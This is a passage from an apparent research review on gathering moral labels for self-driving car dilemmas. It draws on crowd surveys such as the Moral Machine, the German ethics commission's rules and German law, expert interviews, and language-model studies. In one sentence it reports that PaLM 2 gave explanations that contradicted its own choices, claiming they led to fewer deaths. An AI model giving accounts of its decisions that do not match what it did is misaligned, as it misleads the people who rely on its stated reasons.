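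Knowing which attributes to include mattered more. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) took its rules from ethical theories and applied them to the choices of 51,122 Moral Machine respondents with complete sessions. Classical utilitarianism became "save the most human lives". Hedonistic utilitarianism became "save the most years of life", with a child counting for 75 years, an adult for 50 and a senior for 25. A contractarian rule protected pedestrians who were crossing legally. None of the six theories had a rule about gender, fitness or social status, because they don't distinguish between people on those grounds.

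In the rough forecast above, replacing the gender, fitness and status rules with coin tosses lowers the agreement rate from 67.0% to 62.2%. Dropping age as well, as the German ethics commission's rule would require, lowers it to 58.4%. Rules about crossing signals would recover some of the lost agreement. But experts who wrote their rules without looking at the crowd's answers could easily match the crowd less well than Steed and Williams's heuristics did. That gap would reflect a disagreement between the experts and the crowd about which factors should count, not a failure of weak supervision.

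A moral theory can also be turned into a rule in different ways, and Kuilman and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on how they formulated each theory. They treat a dilemma as ambiguous when a theory favours neither outcome, much as a labelling function abstains. They left out virtue ethics because it was too hard to formalise.

Other work on weak supervision has the same circularity. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) analyses existing preference data before writing functions that pick the better of two responses from a language model. This is a sensible way to extend an existing set of labels, but it can't show how well rules would work where there are no labels, which is when they would save the most effort. A fair test for driving dilemmas would have people write their rules before seeing any Moral Machine results.

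### What a neural network found that simple rules miss

Agrawal and colleagues openly used crowd answers to improve a set of rules. They fitted simple models and a neural network to the same dilemmas, looked for cases where the predictions differed widely, and added rules to the simple models to bring their predictions closer to the network's. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted respondents' choices in the first study, which used 12,478,340 answers, and in the later, larger study.

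| Model | First study | Later study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All characters have the same value | 57.1% | – |
| One value for humans, another for animals | 63.0% | – |
| A separate value for each type of character | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Separate values, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, plus rules for six attributes, such as age and species | 77.1% | 76.0% |
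| The same, plus finer distinctions and combinations of rules | – | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 76.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues compared the simple model with the network because the largest gaps between a model and the raw data often come from faults in the data. In one dilemma, a car had to hit either four people (a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive) or a dog and three cats. More than 99% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% did. Agrawal and colleagues call this result noise, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference across 649 independent answers. A recording error or repeated submissions would be a more likely cause. Whatever the cause, a majority vote on this dilemma would have produced a nearly unanimous label that contradicts almost everything else in the data.

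Some of the network's improvements came from dilemmas between humans and animals. In one, the car was heading for a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally, and could swerve and hit a cat that was crossing legally. Respondents saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simple model predicted 41.1%. The simple model added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and their sum outweighed the difference between the values it gave the woman and the cat.

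A majority vote among labelling functions could make the same mistake. If "save whoever is crossing legally" and "stay on course" both voted for the cat, they would outvote "save humans" by two to one. Agrawal and colleagues fixed their model by adding a rule that always favours humans in dilemmas between humans and animals.

Respondents were less willing to save criminals, which was an exception to the new rule. The team confirmed this in a Mechanical Turk experiment, one of a set with 2,086 participants. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people.

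Respondents largely excused children who crossed illegally on their own, but were harsher when an adult crossed with them. A model that adds up separate values can't capture this, because adding one adult to each side doesn't change the difference between the two totals. In the follow-up experiment, the effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected it.

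The last pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal. If the person in the car's path was someone respondents tended to favour, such as a woman or an athlete, they treated that person as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian. They treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if that person were crossing illegally. All four comparisons that tested for this difference were significant.

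The final set of rules predicted choices as well as the network, so written rules can be as accurate as a model that people can't easily interpret. But finding the rules and setting their weights took millions of crowd answers. In the first study, the network predicted choices better than the simple models only when trained on more than about 100,000 answers.

Adding rules for six attributes raised overall accuracy by less than a percentage point in both studies. Without those rules, however, the model predicted the wrong answer to a whole group of dilemmas that required choosing between a person and an animal. A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide systematic errors in the labels for particular kinds of dilemma.

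### The kidney test

Steed and Williams's second test used rules that respondents had reported themselves. The data came from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), for which 289 people recruited on Mechanical Turk decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy. Every respondent judged all 28 possible pairs of these eight kinds of patient, making 8,092 choices in total.

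| Method | Vehicle test | Kidney test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on heuristics with equal votes | 66.8% | 81.1% |
| Heuristics weighted by popularity | – | 85.6% |
| Classifier trained on respondents' choices | 69.8% | 86.0% |
| Earlier model of the same kind of data | about 75% | 85.8% |

Three rules were common in respondents' explanations. Where they applied, "choose the younger patient" was right 83.2% of the time, "choose the patient who drinks less" 78.8%, and "choose the patient with no other health issues" 61.0%. The popularity weights are based on the scores from the previous section, which exclude 35 people who gave no strategy or none that matched.

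The weights matter because the three rules tie in six of the 28 pairs. For example, when a young patient who drinks little but has had cancer is paired with a young heavy drinker who is otherwise healthy, one rule favours the first, another favours the second, and the age rule abstains. According to the scores that Freedman and colleagues fitted to the eight kinds of patient, breaking these ties with a coin toss would lower agreement with the crowd by about 3.9 percentage points. That is most of the 4.5-point gap between equal and weighted votes.

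Adding up the popularity weights ranks the eight kinds of patient in the same order as the crowd's choices. The weighted vote favors a healthy older patient over a younger one, which one respondent would never have accepted, but it correctly predicts the group's choice. The fitted scores imply that about 66% of respondents would choose the older patient.

A method that gets the order right can't improve its agreement with the crowd any further. The fitted scores put this ceiling at about 85%, but it must be slightly higher, because the classifier trained on respondents' choices reached 86.0%. With 8,092 choices, chance could easily produce the 0.4-point gap between that classifier and the weighted heuristics.

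The design of the kidney survey also made the test easier. Before the main survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 other people which attributes ought to affect who gets a kidney and which ought not to. Eighty said age ought to count, 53 said health-related behaviour such as drinking, and 44 said general health. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably inflated its count. The main survey used only these three attributes, so a respondent needed just three short rules to cover every pair, and all three rules used attributes that people were willing to defend. A Moral Machine respondent who chose to save the thinner person might hesitate to write that down as a rule.

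The result is therefore good evidence that a few weighted rules can summarise a group's choices when there are few attributes, but weaker evidence that researchers can ask for rules instead of labels. Respondents first compared patients in a survey that covered every possible pair, then described how they had decided, so they had worked out their rules while producing the labels the rules were meant to replace. Steed and Williams note that the weighted model used no manually labelled comparisons, but they still had to read and code the written explanations by hand.

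### The rules people say they use

The kidney test does not show whether individuals follow the rules they report. Steed and Williams could have checked each person's stated strategy against that person's own 28 choices, but they report only results for the whole group. The three rules could predict the majority well even if many individuals described their own decisions inaccurately.

The 20 interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggest that people's rules are often more complicated than "choose the younger patient". Half the participants transformed the information before using it, for example by applying a threshold. Some ignored certain attributes to simplify a decision, and some gave patients points for each favourable attribute and compared the totals. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty or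 a lack of confidence.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models that can follow rules of this kind. Each model scores a patient's attributes, then compares the two patients' totals. It can give one dependent and three dependents the same score, or ignore an attribute. The score for one attribute can also depend on another. For example, one participant seemed to care how many years of life a transplant would add only if the patient had no dependents.

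Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on choices not used to fit it. Their data came from two studies of real people, with 15 and 40 participants, and from five simulated decision-makers programmed with rules from the interviews.

| Model | Study one | Study two | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (one fixed weight per attribute) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
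| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The rule-based model beat logistic regression by four percentage points for the simulated decision-makers, which did use thresholds and points, but it had almost no advantage for real people. People may apply their rules less strictly than they say, or fixed weights may give nearly the same answers in most of the pairs they saw. We can't tell which from agreement rates, because two models can predict the same choices equally well even if they represent the decision process differently.

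## Expert labels from commissions, philosophers and vehicle engineers

A fair test of heuristics needs rules that people wrote before seeing any Moral Machine results. Germany's 20 rules for automated driving come close to meeting this requirement. A government commission published them in June 2017, more than a year before "The Moral Machine Experiment" appeared. Three of the rules cover crashes in which the car can't avoid harm.

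### The German commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met on 30 September 2016. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists 14 members, with more lawyers and industry figures than moral philosophers. The chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Other members included professors of criminal law, internet law and business ethics, a retired federal prosecutor, a bishop, the heads of the national automobile club and the consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

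The members split into five working groups, including one on unavoidable harm led by the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf. The full commission met five times, questioned outside experts and went on test drives in experimental cars. It wrote general rules and did not record each member's verdict on a list of cases, so we can't count how many of the 14 would have swerved in a given dilemma.

Rule 7 puts human life first, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that following the rule could sometimes cause serious harm, since hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill and a crash might bring down a city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because current technology can follow it and the rule would reduce harm in most accidents.

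Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission says these choices depend on the situation and on people's unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can standardise them or program an ethically unquestionable answer. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully under German law but may not be culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, based on the circumstances, and the commission doubts that a programmer can turn such judgements into general instructions in advance.

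Lin draws the opposite lesson from this difference. He thinks programmers owe a better decision than a startled driver because they have time to think. The commission worries about what programmers can't know and about who decides. It imagines a driver on a hillside road who must either go over a cliff or head towards children playing ahead. A human driver can choose to accept death, but in an automated car a programmer has already made that choice for the driver. The commission considers this a loss of self-determination, even if the programmed answer is correct.

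Rule 9 has four parts:

- It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, and gives age, gender and physical or mental constitution as examples.
- It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- It says that people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who don't.

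The second and third parts seem to conflict. The commission begins its explanation with a 2006 ruling on Germany's Aviation Security Act, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. The commission says programming a car is different because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. If a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the person it eventually kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone in advance but will harm a few people nobody can yet identify.

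The commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It considers an exception for when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car can save. Choosing the fewest deaths seems reasonable there, but the members could not reach a consensus and asked for further research.

Lin's case of the girl and the grandmother, in which both die unless the car swerves, has this structure. With three people on one side and one on the other, the possible exception would allow the car to save the three. With one on each side, rule 9 bars the car from choosing by age. The exception applies less clearly when a car heading for three people could swerve into one who was in no danger.

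### Where the commission and the crowd disagree

The nine factors in the Moral Machine give a way to compare the two sets of views.

| Factor | Whom the crowd tended to spare | The commission's position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species | Humans | Humans come before animals (rule 7) | Agreement |
| Number | The larger group | Reducing injuries may be justifiable, but offsetting victims is prohibited (rule 9) | Open |
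| Age | The young | No distinction allowed (rule 9) | Conflict |
| Gender | Women | No distinction allowed (rule 9) | Conflict |
| Fitness | Fit people | No distinction by physical constitution (rule 9) | Conflict |
| Social status | Executives over homeless people | Not among the examples in rule 9, but the ban covers any personal feature | Conflict |
| Crossing legally | People crossing legally | No rule mentions it | Open |
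| Passengers or pedestrians | Pedestrians, slightly | People who create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't (rule 9) | Partial agreement |
| Staying on course | Whoever survives if the car stays on course, slightly | No rule mentions it | Open |

The passenger row shows only partial agreement because the commission also says that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people, and it would not oblige passengers to die for strangers. The commission does not say whether a pedestrian on a crossing counts as helping to create the risk.

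The crowd has a strong preference in only one of the four conflicts, the one over age, and that preference depends partly on how researchers asked the question. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, a majority wanted the car to treat young and old equally, which is closer to the commission's position than to that of the Moral Machine's visitors.

The comparison also shows how few labels the rules would produce. Rule 7, written as a labelling function, would label the two dilemmas in a Moral Machine session that set humans against pets. In the eight dilemmas about age, gender, fitness or status, rule 9 forbids the car to use the attribute that separates the two groups. The two about number fall under the parts of rule 9 that seem to conflict. The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people might settle some of these cases, but a researcher would first have to decide who counts as uninvolved.

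This low coverage is partly deliberate, since a commission that believes nobody can standardise choices between lives has a reason to abstain. But the car still has to do something, and the rules don't say whether it should stay on course, choose at random or follow some other procedure that ignores who the people are.

### From the commission's rules to law

In August 2017 Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2017) promised to make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents legally binding. Its plan lists three of them: cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people comes before preventing damage to property, and nobody may rank people by personal features. The list does not mention the number of victims. The government also promised more research into dilemmas.

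The government's bill followed in 2021 under the title *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to avoid and reduce damage;
- takes account of the importance of what is at stake when some damage is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority; and
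- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

The act came into force on 28 July 2021. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), the official explanation says these requirements take account of the commission's findings.

The provision turns rule 7 and the ban on personal features into law, but not the ban on offsetting victims, and it does not require manufacturers to save the larger group. A car that counted victims would not violate its wording, although the constitutional ruling that troubled the commission could still be an obstacle.

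The ban on personal characteristics is also easier to follow than it may seem, because a manufacturer can comply without needing a correct label for the girl and the grandmother, by building a system that never estimates anyone's age. The law restricts what information the car may use and does not label the choice between the two people.

A 2022 ordinance sets out the detailed approval rules. It also prohibits a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives from giving those people's protection lower priority than its occupants'. A car therefore cannot be designed to always put its occupants first, but the rule does not require it to always sacrifice them.

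So far, the German rules apply to very few cars. They cover Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without supervision in approved areas. In *Autonomes Fahren* (completed in May 2026), the research service of the German parliament reports that manufacturers have not introduced such systems in significant numbers. The same is true of Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some situations but may require a person to take over. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for Level 3 cars but announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering the feature because of high costs and low demand. A government bill introduced that year would simplify the legal terms for automated driving.

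The European Union has adopted similar limits. Its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles bans weighting people by personal characteristics or ranking those outside the car below those inside. The German Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) notes that EU approval of Level 4 vehicles is still limited to small series of up to 1,500.

In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. Its members included Jean-François Bonnefon, who had led the American surveys on self-sacrificing cars. The group recommended looking at how the car distributes risk in all its driving, and treating its behaviour in a dilemma as acceptable if that behaviour results from a fair distribution. A researcher who follows this advice would collect labels for patterns of risk over many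 trips, as in Krügel and Uhl's survey about where a car should position itself, rather than for choices between two deaths.

### GenEth: learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

The commission started with principles and left particular cases open. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's program GenEth instead starts with ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and infers a principle that fits them all. The Andersons use only cases on which ethicists agree. They expect such agreement to be fairly common, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

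For each case in GenEth, an ethicist describes two actions and names the features that matter morally, such as harm or respect for a person's autonomy. Each feature gives rise to a duty, such as preventing harm. The ethicist then rates, in whole numbers, how far each action fulfils or violates each duty. GenEth subtracts one action's ratings from the other's and learns from the differences.

In this invented example with two duties, an assisted-driving system has to decide whether to take control from a human driver. The numbers are the ratings for taking control minus the ratings for leaving the driver in charge.

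| Case | Preventing harm | Respecting the driver's autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver has not braked for a person ahead | +2 | −2 | Take control |
| The driver is steering around an object into a clear lane | 0 | −2 | Leave the driver in charge |

The program uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples and counterexamples. It begins with a general rule under which any action is preferable to any other. This gives the wrong answer in the second case, where taking control is worse. The program therefore adds a minimum, so that an action is preferable if its difference on preventing harm is at least 1. The revised rule gets the first case right and no longer recommends taking control in the second.

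It still doesn't explain why leaving the driver in charge is better in the second case. For that action, the differences are 0 for harm and +2 for autonomy. So the program adds that an action is also preferable if its difference is at least 0 on harm and at least 1 on autonomy. The two parts together fit both verdicts. They mean that the system should do whatever prevents more harm, and respect the driver's autonomy when that causes no extra harm. The ethicists never stated this ranking of the two duties, but their verdicts imply it.

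A person can read the resulting principle and check it, which is harder with the random forest that Steed and Williams trained. The principle also applies to new cases if someone can rate the actions on the same duties. But those ratings are also expert judgements, so two ethicists who rate the loss of autonomy differently may end up with different principles even when they agree on every verdict.

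The Andersons' driving domain is also about when a car should take control from its driver. The duties include preventing collisions, staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit, respecting the driver's autonomy and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case, a driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and in another, a driver has not started to brake for a person in the road. The car does not have to choose between two victims in these cases, so the driving principle does not provide labels for the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

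To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about assisted driving, medication reminders, medical treatment, and search and rescue. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the answer derived from GenEth's principles, and on every question a majority chose that answer.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. Some of the questions also came from the cases GenEth had learned from. The test shows that the principles can reproduce the views of a few other ethicists, but the panel was too small to show that ethicists in general agree.

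The reliance on agreement is a particular problem in crash dilemmas. The Andersons think machines shouldn't act on their own in areas where ethicists disagree. The German commission rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but could not agree on whether a car should minimise deaths when several people are already in immediate danger. GenEth would have no agreed verdict to learn from in the second kind of case. When a car's brakes fail, there is also no time to refer the decision to a person, as a medication robot can refer a disputed case to a nurse.

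### Philosophers rate everyday driving

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger group of trained philosophers about driving. They recruited through a philosophy mailing list and university departments in the United States and Canada, and required at least a master's degree in philosophy. Of the 306 people who finished the survey, they removed 32 who had given the same rating throughout, leaving 274.

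The study was designed to test the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, which holds that people judge a situation by the character and intentions of the person acting, whether the act follows the rules, and how things turn out. Each of the three could be good or bad, which gives eight versions of a story.

In the intersection story, a parent is late driving a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up to beat the red light. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the pet story, a son who is either compassionate or resentful drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. He either obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and either delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

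Each participant read one randomly chosen version of each story and rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. They gave one rating for themselves and another for society, and Pflanzer and colleagues averaged the two.

All three factors affected the ratings. Following the rules mattered most, explaining about 10% of the variation, compared with 5% for the driver's character and 4% for the outcome. The factors also influenced each other. These are the average ratings for the intersection story:

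| | Speeds up | Stops | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

Stopping at the light raised the caring parent's rating much more than the abusive parent's. A model that adds separate points for character and conduct would miss this difference, much as simple models of Moral Machine answers missed the effect of an adult crossing with a child.

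Pflanzer and colleagues also expected philosophers' theories to affect their ratings, with utilitarians caring most about outcomes, deontologists (who judge acts by duties and rules) about conduct, and virtue ethicists about character. They used an 11-item questionnaire to sort participants into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists. They found no significant difference in how much weight the three groups gave each factor, and suggest that people may share a core of moral intuitions about traffic.

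The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With only 37 deontologists, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The questionnaire also didn't separate the groups cleanly. The virtue ethicists gave high scores to all three kinds of consideration, including an average of 5.93 out of 7 for consequences, higher than the utilitarians' average. Pflanzer and colleagues also estimated each person's weights for the three factors to look for individual differences, but two ratings per person can't determine three weights.

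The model also fitted one of the two stories poorly. The factors explained about 49% of the variation in ratings of the intersection story, which is about a parent and a yellow light, but only 8% for the pet story, where the overall result was not significant. Pflanzer and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the pet story, so the repeated analysis rests on a single story.

The drivers in both stories were human. An autonomous vehicle can stop at a light and can cause an accident, but it isn't caring or abusive, so it's unclear what the character factor would mean for it. Participants also knew how each trip had ended, whereas a car has to act before the outcome occurs. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk.

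These answers are moral ratings of conduct in everyday traffic, where the worst outcome is a minor accident. They could help to train a car to drive acceptably in those conditions, but they don't show which of two groups the philosophers think a car should spare.

### Interviews with vehicle experts

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 technical and regulatory experts, 24 in a Swiss group and 22 in an international one. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing autonomous vehicles. Ten had broader experience in artificial intelligence, automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators.

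The interviewers described two dilemmas. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians it knows nothing about. The experts could say what they would want to know before programming the car's response. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

After each answer, the interviewers changed the details to see whether the expert would answer differently. They might add people to one side, make someone younger or pregnant, or say that a pedestrian was on the wrong side of the road.

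| Response to the changed details | Experts |
| --- | --- |
| Changed their answer to both dilemmas | 8 |
| Changed their answer only to the dilemma with two pedestrians | 6 |
| Changed their answer only to the boulder dilemma | 2 |
| Changed neither answer | 13 |
| Wavered but did not commit to a new answer | 11 |
| Gave no usable answer | 6 |

Of the 40 experts who gave usable answers, 16 changed at least one answer and only 13 held firm throughout. The interviewers had changed the facts, so these reversals don't mean that the experts' judgements were unstable. Someone who would spare one pedestrian over another may reverse that choice without being inconsistent when three more people join the other side. The 11 who wavered are a bigger problem for anyone collecting labels, because a form with two boxes would have recorded a clear choice for each of them.

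The six who gave no usable answer mostly rejected the question. One said the car might brake in time, and another said the car would have more than two options. A third suggested tossing a coin, and said the technology should be stopped if it wasn't good enough to make such cases very rare.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives when explaining why they had changed or kept an answer, but this does not mean that all 17 favored saving more lives. Some simply wanted to save more people. Others gave practical reasons, for example that steering away from a group is safer because a car can predict one person's movements better than a group's. One expert reported under this theme argued against counting lives, because doctors may not kill a healthy person for organs that would save ten others.

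Ten experts gave priority to the rules of the road. Several would have the car hit a pedestrian on the wrong side, and some would not let it mount the pavement no matter how many passengers it carried. One expert strongly disagreed and called the idea of jaywalking unethical because it takes public space away from people.

Ten experts also appealed to responsibility. Eight of them refused to change their answer to the boulder dilemma because the passenger, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling by car. This argument is close to the last part of the German commission's rule 9. One expert applied it even to children in the car, since their parents had put them there.

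Two smaller groups of experts held views that conflict with German rules. Five experts would consider the potential victims' personal characteristics, such as their value to society. Three insisted that the car must always protect its occupant.

Milford and colleagues describe the experts who favoured saving more lives as directly opposed to the German commission. That overstates the difference, because the commission's rule 9 allows general programming that reduces injuries, and the commission could not agree on the hardest cases. They also read the German guideline as placing more risk on pedestrians who cross on a red light, although none of its 20 rules mentions red lights.

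Milford and colleagues' figures can't be compared with crowd percentages, because they show how many experts changed their minds but not how many first chose each outcome. Each expert also heard different follow-up questions, so the interviews don't show whether experts care more about the number of people involved or about road rules. A count of first answers would have allowed at least a rough comparison with Habla and colleagues' Swedish survey, whose falling-rock dilemma closely resembles the boulder dilemma in the interviews. Respondents in that survey sacrificed the passengers in most cases.

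An earlier paper from the same project, *Bearing the weight* by Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024), is about how experts see their own role. It is based on interviews with 24 experts in Switzerland, who appear to be the Swiss group from the larger study. Twelve accepted that programmers or designers like themselves bear some moral responsibility for what the cars do, while five said they personally bore none. Only one had thought systematically about the basis of their moral views, and 11 traced these views to their upbringing.

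Many of the 24 experts wanted a clear and simple framework from government or industry, rather than engineers' personal values, to decide how a car behaves in a crash. Milford and colleagues conclude that the experts don't feel well equipped to make these ethical decisions. Engineers know far more than the public about what a car can detect and predict, but by their own account this doesn't qualify them to label dilemmas.

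### What companies disclose

Manufacturers have revealed little about how their cars would choose between victims. In the best-known statement, a Mercedes-Benz manager said in a 2016 interview that the company's cars would save the people inside. After heavy criticism, Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, replied that it had made no such decision and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives. The provision on occupants in Germany's 2022 ordinance is sometimes called the "Mercedes rule".

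Milford and colleagues also mention a 2014 Google patent for a car that chooses its position within a lane to reduce its own risk. The patent concerns ordinary driving and doesn't show that any car on the road uses the method. They suspect that commercial interests lie behind both cases, since customers may not want a car that could put other people's safety before theirs. One of their interviewees had heard from several companies that the occupants' survival came first, but this account is second-hand and the companies are unnamed.

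Regulators could require more openness. In 2016 the US road-safety agency asked manufacturers to explain, in a voluntary safety assessment, how their cars would handle ethical conflicts. It dropped the topic from its guidance the following year. As a result, outsiders have little information beyond a disputed interview and a patent, and neither shows how a car would choose between two groups of pedestrians.

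### What each expert source provides

| Source | Experts | What they considered | What they produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German commission | 14 members from law, ethics, industry and other fields | Automated driving in general, with a few example cases | 20 rules, three of them about unavoidable harm |
| GenEth | Ethicists, with a panel of five for the test | Pairs of actions, including when a car should take control from its driver | A principle for each domain |
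| Pflanzer and colleagues | 274 people with philosophy degrees | Two stories each about human drivers | Ratings from 1 to 10 |
| Milford and colleagues | 46 people who develop or regulate vehicles | Two crash dilemmas with varying follow-up questions | Interviews |

None of these expert sources is a large set of labelled AV dilemmas, so nobody could use them to train a classifier the way Steed and Williams did with crowd answers. None put the same dilemmas to both experts and members of the public. The clearest disagreement, over age, is between a rule that 14 people discussed for months and choices that website visitors made between two pictures. To find out how much of this disagreement comes from expertise, researchers would have to give both groups the same cases, the same time and the same list of answers, including the option to treat people equally.

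## Labels from language models

A language model can answer thousands of dilemmas in many languages, so it would be a cheap substitute for a crowd or an expert panel if its answers matched theirs. Researchers have mostly compared model answers with the crowd's.

### Putting the Moral Machine to a model

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) was the first such study. Takemoto generated 50,000 dilemmas using the Moral Machine's method and described each outcome in a short paragraph. In Case 1 of one example, the car stays on course and kills three elderly pedestrians, described as "flouting the law" because they crossed on red, while a man, a woman and a boy in the car survive. In Case 2, the car swerves, killing the passengers and sparing the pedestrians. Takemoto asked the models which case was better for autonomous driving.

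This wording is stronger than what most human respondents saw. Visitors to the website saw a picture of a red signal, while the model's prompt describes the pedestrians as flouting the law. This difference may exaggerate a model's preference for people who cross legally.

Takemoto discarded any answer that didn't clearly choose a case. This removed about 5% of the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 20% from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never chose, so Takemoto left it out. The remaining answers went through the same AMCE calculation as the human ones, which gives nine effects for each model. The distance between a model and the crowd is then

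distance = √ Σ (model's AMCE − crowd's AMCE)²

with the sum taken over the nine factors. A distance of 0 means that every effect is the same.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Takemoto's method averages out this randomness over thousands of different dilemmas. This gives stable estimates of effects, but it doesn't show whether a model would give the same dilemma the same label twice.

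### Results for models from 2023 to 2025

Among the mid-2023 models that Takemoto tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to the crowd and Google's PaLM 2 was furthest away. PaLM 2 tended slightly toward saving the smaller group. When Takemoto prompted it to explain such choices, its explanations often contradicted its labels by stating that the choice would lead to fewer deaths.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) compared 52 models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,000 to 50,000 dilemmas each. Distances from human preferences ranged from 0.6 for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to 2.0 for two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-weight models, but it was also 0.9 for open-weight models with more than 10 billion parameters.

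Model updates sometimes reversed a preference. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an effect of 0.7 in favour of passengers in early versions and in favour of pedestrians in a later one. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people crossing legally in March 2023 and was almost neutral from June. Labels from "GPT-3.5" would be impossible to interpret without the version date.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 75 model configurations, 95% of them released in 2024 or 2025. On average, a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to the crowd's judgments. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model roughly 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

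### Why a short distance doesn't mean good labels

These studies compare how strong preferences are, but a label records only the preferred outcome. The nine human effects in the earlier table are enough to calculate how two hypothetical models would score. One chooses at random, and the other uses only the character attribute that a dilemma tests and always spares the group that the crowd tends to spare.

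| Imaginary model | Distance from the crowd | Expected agreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses at random | 1.07 | 50% |
| Always spares the group the crowd favours | 1.65 | 68% |

The second model produces much better labels but is further from the crowd, because it always spares humans over pets and respondents did so only 79% of the time. GPT-4's effects for species and number were above 0.9, which Ahmad and Takemoto treat as excessive. Effects this large are harmless to someone who needs one label per dilemma, but they would matter if the model were supposed to reproduce the spread of human answers. The median open-weight model was further from the crowd than a coin toss would be, but this doesn't show that its labels were worse.

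Agreement with individual choices would be a better test. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that six open-weight models' predictions on Moral Machine dilemmas were 40% to 71% accurate without an additional signal and 61% to 70% accurate with it. The models could also escalate a decision instead of acting on their own prediction, and with the signal they did so in 68% to 98% of cases. Escalating that often may be sensible for software that advises people, but a car with failed brakes cannot refer the decision to someone else.

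### Languages and cultures

A model that matches the worldwide average can still misrepresent most countries. For example, the Eastern and Southern clusters differ so much over sparing the young that no single set of answers can match both. Takemoto acknowledges that the human average comes mostly from Western respondents.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) compared models with respondents country by country. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each in two orders, which made 98,440 versions. They tested 19 models, the newest from 2024, and matched languages to countries by number of speakers.

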